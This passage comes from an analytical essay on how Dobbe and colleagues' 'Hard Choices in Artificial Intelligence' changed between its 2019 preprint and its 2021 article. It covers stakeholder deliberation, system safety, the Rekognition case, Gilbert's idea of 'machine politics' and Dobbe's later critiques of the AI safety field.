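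For Rekognition, this becomes a choice between two kinds of oversight. If its user agreements are private contracts, *private certification* could attest which features and uses of data the system forbids. If they are public assurances, Rekognition is more like a public utility, and *public accreditation* should guarantee that people's legal protections come first in every use. The preprint doesn't choose between them, but it asks administrators to say openly whether they are treating people as consumers or citizens, and to preserve both exit and voice. Under *public accountability*, the virtue for this stage, anyone can leave, but enough people stay because they trust that they can raise concerns.

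The preprint's two practical examples are weak. To preserve exit, Amazon might let vulnerable groups opt out of a face recognition system run by a public body. But the police would be very unlikely to let people remove their own arrest photos, and a street camera would have to scan a person's face before it could exempt them. To preserve voice, Amazon might give its contractors a standard agreement to pass on to everyone whose data the system uses. The agreement would inform people but give them no way to object.

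The word "users" also leaves out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. A man stopped by officers from a sheriff's office that uses Rekognition can't cancel the contract, as the office can. Dobbe and colleagues recognised in 2019 that systems burden groups nobody had counted as users, but they still framed the questions about exit and voice around users. In the later versions, they asked the same questions about all stakeholders and added that voice matters more where leaving has become difficult, as on social media.

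### Who takes part, and who decides?

The 2019 preprint never defines a stakeholder. Dobbe and colleagues later adopted a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, that covers everyone whom an AI system involves or affects, "directly or indirectly". For face recognition in a city, this means every resident and visitor, including victims of crime who might want the police to have it. The broad definition makes it harder to overlook people, but a team that can interview only thirty of them still needs a way to choose whom to interview, and to weigh a wrongly stopped man's objection against a shopkeeper's wish for protection.

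A more serious gap is that the preprint offers no way to end a disagreement with stakeholders short of abandoning the project. It also doesn't say who may make that decision or how much dissent would justify it. If one objector can stop a project, one person could block a medical system that many patients need. If the developer decides, the objectors depend on its goodwill. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* points out that consensus becomes less likely as the number of citizens grows, and that people who still disagree after long discussion need some way to combine their views, such as a majority vote. Dobbe and colleagues borrowed Anderson's emphasis on dissent but left out the voting that her account of democracy includes. A city council could, for example, vote on face recognition after public hearings and be required to vote again after a year of use. The council would then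 have a decision to act on, and the losing side would have a set date to reopen it.

None of the versions reports a trial on a real project. The discussion of Rekognition applies the framework to a past dispute that the authors knew from published documents. It suggests questions Amazon might have asked itself, but gives no evidence that engineers could use the framework, that companies would pay for the consultation, or that the resulting systems would be safer. In 2021 the authors called their framework a "conceptual depiction" and left its practical forms in particular fields to future work.

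Dobbe and colleagues would probably reply that a demand for a decision rule misses the point. They write in the 2019 conclusion that "deliberation is the goal of AI Safety, not the procedure" for ensuring it. On this view, a fixed rule for closing debate would try to settle both values and procedure at the outset, which is what they criticise in reward learning. They also decline to recommend particular laws, since these depend on the field and the country.

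That is a good reason not to prescribe one voting rule for every AI system. But each project still needs some rule, because its developers must eventually release the system or hold it back, and either choice favours one side of the argument. The 2021 versions change the sentence to "not just the procedure", which makes deliberation a procedure as well as a goal. They still don't specify how that procedure should reach a decision when people continue to disagree.

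## What changed between the 2019 preprint and the 2021 article?

Between November 2019 and July 2021, Dobbe and colleagues rewrote nearly the whole paper. They still held that mathematics alone cannot settle what safety means, but they changed how they described the problem, where they located safety and what they expected of developers. The list of references grew from 48 to more than 130.

| | 2019 preprint | 2021 article |
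|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Normative uncertainty" about which values should guide a system | "Normative indeterminacy", where no agreed standard exists |
| Safety | Machines "avoiding harm to people and the environment" | "An emergent property" of people and technology together |
| Development | Three stages in a line | Four practices in a cycle |
| Vagueness | Four positions, with intuitive comparability as the fourth | Three positions, each paired with a form of feedback |
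| Cases and policy | Amazon's Rekognition | OECD principles and the EU's proposed AI law |
| Users | Mainly consumers or mainly citizens | Both at once |
| Developers | "Have the responsibility to take a political stance" | "Subject to power differentials themselves" |

Much of the political argument survived. Both versions draw on Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" for the view that every technology is political, and on Elizabeth Anderson for the value of dissent. Both use the concepts of exit and voice, and both make deliberation the goal of AI safety. Both also end with a line adapted from the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. In the 2019 version, AI's "capacity for value alignment" makes commitments possible and its "inclination to misalignment" makes them necessary. The 2021 version uses "specification" and "misspecification" instead. A specification here is the full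 description of a task, including what the system can sense, how it models its surroundings and what it aims for.

### From uncertainty to indeterminacy

In the 2019 preprint, "normative uncertainty" covered the whole dispute over values. The 2021 article narrows it to "the unknown features of an environment that the agent must learn". For cases where there is nothing to learn, Dobbe and colleagues introduce *normative indeterminacy*, "the lack of prior standards or forms of consensus" about a system. For example, a delivery robot in a hospital can learn from experience how much room nurses need to pass with a bed. But if the hospital has never considered whether the robot may cross a ward where a patient is dying, the staff have to make a rule because there is none for the robot to learn.

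The old term was a poor fit for the argument. It was the title of William MacAskill's 2014 thesis, and Dobbe and colleagues rejected his approach in the preprint's appendix. "Uncertainty" also implies that there is an answer people haven't found yet. The new term makes the objection to value alignment clearer. If there is no standard, more data will only record what people did before anyone had decided on one.

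An alignment researcher could reply that a system can learn how opinions are distributed and take the disagreement into account. Knowing the distribution would be useful, but somebody would still have to choose how the system weighs one group's view against another's.

The definition of indeterminacy also covers both the hospital, which has no standard, and the dispute between Amazon and the ACLU, who each had a standard and rejected the other's. The hospital staff may be able to work out a rule together, but Amazon and the ACLU would probably need a legislature or a court to decide between them. The 2021 article prescribes feedback and deliberation for both cases, which suits the hospital better.

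### Safety as a property of the whole system

The 2019 preprint compared AI safety to maintaining the cables of a suspension bridge, with developers responsible for preserving people's ability to compare their values. The 2021 article dropped this comparison and drew instead on Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. It credits the book to "Leveson and Moses", but Leveson is the sole author, and Dobbe's later chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits her alone.

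Leveson treats safety as *emergent*, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact. Accidents can therefore happen even when every part works as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from past disasters, also emphasises this point. Suppose face recognition software shows an officer the five most similar arrest photos, as its makers intended. The officer follows the department's manual, picks the closest match and arrests a man who merely resembles the suspect. No part has failed, and a more accurate program might not have helped, since the culprit's photo may not have been in the database.

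Engineers in this tradition start by defining the losses they want to prevent, such as a wrongful arrest. They then identify hazards, the states of the system that can lead to those losses, and impose constraints to keep the system out of them. One constraint might forbid officers to arrest anyone based on a match alone. Safety becomes a control problem because someone has to check that the constraint holds in practice and correct the system when it does not.

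This leads to *cybernetics*, the study of how systems respond to feedback. Feedback is information about the results of an action that is used to guide later actions. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to bring it closer to a target. The 2021 article treats dissent as an unusual kind of feedback that challenges the grounds on which people had agreed to a specification. It is like someone objecting to the target temperature, an objection the thermostat cannot detect.

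The new account of safety explains well why testing a model on its own is not enough, but it does less to show that safety is contested. An airliner's safety also depends on how pilots, software and maintenance crews interact, yet nearly everyone agrees that it should not crash. Engineers can use Leveson's method to work out how to prevent a loss once they have defined it, but people may still disagree about what counts as a loss. For instance, they may disagree about whether an accurate search of a protest crowd counts.

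Dobbe and colleagues blur this difference by using "emergent" in two senses. They support Leveson's claim with a remark by Halloran and colleagues, who study participatory design, that "values emerge, whether you look for them or not". They had already used the remark in the preprint to support the idea that people discover and express their values during a design project. That may be true, but Leveson means something else by an emergent property.

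### Four practices instead of three stages

The framework in the 2019 preprint ran from design through training to deployment, although the preprint already described development as iterative. The 2021 article presents development as a cycle in which each hard choice can lead a team back to the specification.

| Practice | What people have to settle | Dilemma | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification | Whom the system serves, what it is for and who answers for it | Inclusion or resolution | Solidarity |
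| Featurization | What the system can represent | Underfeaturized or misfeaturized | Context discernment |
| Optimization | What counts as good performance and how to test it | Verification or validation | Stewardship |
| Integration | How people oversee the system in use | Exit or voice | Public accountability |

The main addition is *sociotechnical specification*. Although the framework has no fixed starting point, a team has to formulate a problem before it can solve it, and the 2019 version did not treat this step separately. *Inclusion* concerns who takes part and how much power each party has. *Resolution* concerns which results the project should deliver and how the parties will reach a decision. A city considering face recognition could invite the police, shopkeepers, residents and people with arrest records. A wider group is less likely to agree on one set of requirements, but a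 group small enough to agree may have left out the people most likely to object.

Under *Solidarity*, designers should create channels for stakeholders to help determine the specification. They must resolve in advance any indeterminacy that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for stakeholders to interpret as it affects them. This rule is sensible when everyone knows what successful operation is, as with a railway signal. But Amazon and the ACLU disagreed about what it would be for Rekognition, so applying the rule there assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

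The dilemma of *featurization* replaces the 2019 choice between model-based and model-free learning, and is clearer. A program that looks for welfare fraud is underfeaturized if it cannot record illness, because it may then treat an appointment missed through illness as suspicious. It is misfeaturized if it counts living in a poor district as a sign of fraud, and an honest claimant cannot easily argue with the score. A team may also choose a simpler model than it could have built, so that people can understand the model's decisions and hold someone accountable for them.

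The change from team consensus to *stewardship* also changed the question that engineers ask themselves. In 2019 the team had to ask which commitments to "contracted users" its testing required, whereas in 2021 it asks how its internal tests can protect "the validations already endorsed by legal inquiry". This protects the public more than a private contract would, at least where the law addresses the system.

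### Vagueness and forms of feedback

Dobbe and colleagues moved the discussion of vagueness from the appendix into the main text. They also renamed Ruth Chang's idea "parity", her own term, and removed it from the list of positions. Three positions remain, each with a favoured form of feedback.

Epistemicists believe that a boundary or ranking exists even if nobody knows it, so their natural method is *preference learning*, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, as Stuart Russell proposes. The authors object that there may be too little behaviour to learn from, and that observing it closely may require surveillance.

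*Ontic incomparabilism* holds that there is no objective reason to prefer one definition of a concept to another. Its supporters favour *refusal*, the outright rejection of a system, as in Luke Stark's comparison of face recognition to plutonium. Refusal can stop a harmful project, but "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" questions whether it can produce a fairer society by itself.

Semantic indeterminists think a word's meaning depends on the community that uses it. "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" connects this view with research on algorithmic fairness, which pursues *equitable outcomes*. Engineers and the public may mean different things by fairness, so a system can pass a mathematical test without winning the public's trust.

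These pairings make the discussion more practical, since a development team can ask which kinds of feedback it lacks. The 2021 article also corrects a mistake by moving Mark Zuckerberg's bet on a mathematical law of human relationships from semantic indeterminacy to epistemicism. It is less convincing when it goes on to assign one philosophical position to each later practice. For example, it assigns ontic incomparabilism to integration, but whether people can leave a platform has little to do with whether reality has sharp boundaries.

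### Users, developers and the missing case

In the 2019 preprint, administrators had to decide whether users were mainly consumers or mainly citizens. In the 2021 article, Dobbe and colleagues said that people would see themselves as both and that administrators had to respect both roles. They cited the experience of social media. A dissatisfied user can close an account, as a customer would, but may then lose touch with local groups and public debate, so they also have a citizen's interest in how the platform works.

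The new position is more realistic, although it makes exit and voice look less like a dilemma and more like two requirements. The 2021 article also drops the contrast between private certification and public accreditation, which is a loss because it was one of the few places where the framework pointed to different kinds of regulation.

Their view of developers changed in a similar direction. In 2019 they quoted Ben Green's remark that staying apolitical is itself a political stance. In 2021 they called it "too narrow" to leave political reflection to developers, who themselves work under hierarchies, and noted that a few companies control much of the infrastructure. Citing Seda Gürses and Joris van Hoboken, they added that the spread of ready-made software services makes it harder to build values into a design. For example, a small firm that rents face recognition from Amazon cannot change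 how the model represents a face. They had already raised part of this concern in their December 2019 poster, which mentioned non-disclosure agreements and retaliation against technology workers.

The 2021 article removes Rekognition, which would have illustrated this well, and keeps only an unnamed "publicly-operated facial recognition system" in the passage on exit. It also cites, but does not discuss, a *New York Times* report of June 2020 on a man whom police arrested after a face recognition error. That case is stronger than the ACLU's test because it involved actual harm.

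Policy documents take up some of the space. Several definitions, including that of an AI system, come from the OECD. The European Commission's proposed AI law is used as an example of a question left open, because it called for "harmonised standards" but allowed providers some discretion over the technical means of compliance. "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" reasonably treats this as passing the hard choices on to somebody else. The example shows where such choices arise in legislation, but unlike the Rekognition dispute, it has no opposing parties whose arguments a reader can follow.

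The article's 33-entry lexicon is not always helpful. It gives the OECD's broad definition of "stakeholders", then defines "a stakeholder" more narrowly as someone with "a vested interest" in a system's performance and operation. The narrower definition may not cover a man misidentified by software he has never heard of, and a company could use it to leave him out.

### "Machine politics"

The preprint that Dobbe and colleagues posted in June 2021 is nearly the same as the article, but some of the differences affect the argument. The preprint defines a "politics of hard choices", which includes interactions between parties "having or seeking power" over the outcome. The article replaces this with *machine politics*, a "mode of deliberation" among parties "that have power". Read literally, the new definition leaves out people who are still seeking power, whom Dobbe and colleagues most want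 to help. They also softened a sentence near the end, which calls for democratic structures with "the teeth" to respond to hazards in the preprint, but for oversight and dissent that "support machine politics" in the article.

The passage on *fuzziness* also changed. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree, so a man of 45 might count as middle-aged to degree 0.8. The preprint calls fuzziness a sociotechnical "problem", while the article calls it a sociotechnical "commitment" to development as a process of continuing inquiry. The new wording puts more emphasis on deliberation, but it doesn't fit the lexicon, where a commitment is a pledge that developers make to stakeholders.

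Gilbert's Berkeley dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021), develops machine politics at greater length, citing the philosopher Yuk Hui. Gilbert uses the term for both the technical choices that could reorganise an area of life and the organised groups of people who choose among them. In his example, a company that runs self-driving cars in a suburb wants to extend the service to downtown shops. City planners worry that this will disrupt buses that poorer commuters depend on. The company offers to take over the bus routes as well, but there are no agreed criteria for weighing coverage against cost. Gilbert wants the company to present the options in a form that a public utilities commission can examine, so that the commission can set those criteria.

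The example partly answers the question of who decides, which the article leaves open. Gilbert makes designers responsible for the model, transport planners for its effects on other systems, and the commission for the overall purpose. However, many AI products have no such commission, and he does not specify how its members should settle a disagreement. He also proposes "AI clinics", where people could deliberate about real systems while building them.

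Gilbert discusses preference learning in more depth than the article does. He argues that roads would need new sensors and rules to make a driver's behaviour observable before a car could learn the driver's values from demonstrations. Using the method would therefore change the driving it was supposed to learn from. He still values this research because it shows what people would have to decide before a machine could learn from them.

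The dissertation's fourth chapter is another version of "Hard Choices" that includes machine politics and the revised passage on fuzziness. It often uses "I" where the article uses "we", but this is not evidence of who wrote which parts.

### Why did the text change?

In the 2021 acknowledgements, the authors thank readers for feedback on "earlier versions" but don't say what they changed in response. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, ten months after the journal received the manuscript, so the authors must have added the passages about it during revision. It is unknown whether a reviewer asked for them.

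Other explanations are inferences. Dobbe and colleagues thank Gürses and Joan Greenbaum, a pioneer of participatory design, and cite work by both that the 2019 preprint does not cite. Comments from Gürses and Greenbaum may have encouraged the new attention to company power and participation. The reference to Leveson's book links to a copy in Delft's university library, which suggests that Dobbe, who worked at Delft by then, introduced the system safety material. Dobbe and colleagues may have dropped the Rekognition case because they wanted a more general framework, or because Amazon's June 2020 moratorium had made the case look dated.

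The idea of machine politics probably came from Gilbert's dissertation. The only new name in the article's acknowledgements, compared with the preprint's, is the philosopher Alva Noë, who sat on Gilbert's dissertation committee. The dissertation is dated summer 2021, which is consistent with a late change to the article. The discussion of vagueness is older. Gilbert recalls that his ideas on vagueness were already developing when he met two of his Berkeley mentors in fall 2019.

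The 2021 article improved the theory by separating what a machine can learn from what people must decide, and by giving people outside the development team a role from the beginning. The 2019 preprint is in some ways a better guide for a working team, because a reader can test each of its proposals against a dispute between real organisations.

### The authors' later work

Dobbe has since developed the article's system safety argument further. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. Dobbe welcomed the report's recognition that system safety approaches were needed, but complained that the executive summary left this out and that the report concentrated on technical remedies.

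Dobbe's main objection was that the field confuses safety with reliability. A reliable model does what its makers expect, but the people and organisations around it may still use it in a harmful way. He concluded that engineers can never ensure safety through the design of the model alone, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is therefore an oxymoron. The premise is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task lowers the risk in many settings, even if it cannot make any of them safe by itself.

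Dobbe also returned to the political question from "Hard Choices" in his 2025 response, where he criticised the International AI Safety Report for listing risks without explaining how its contributors had negotiated which ones to include. His analysis of safety itself, however, relied mainly on Leveson. He wrote both works alone, so they don't show how Gilbert or Mintz would now develop the framework.

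The original article by Dobbe and colleagues had a modest 15 Scopus citations in September 2025, according to Delft's record. The system safety argument is still being cited. *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, cites Dobbe's 2025 response in arguing that many approaches mistake better performance for safety and leave responsibility to front-line developers or consumers.
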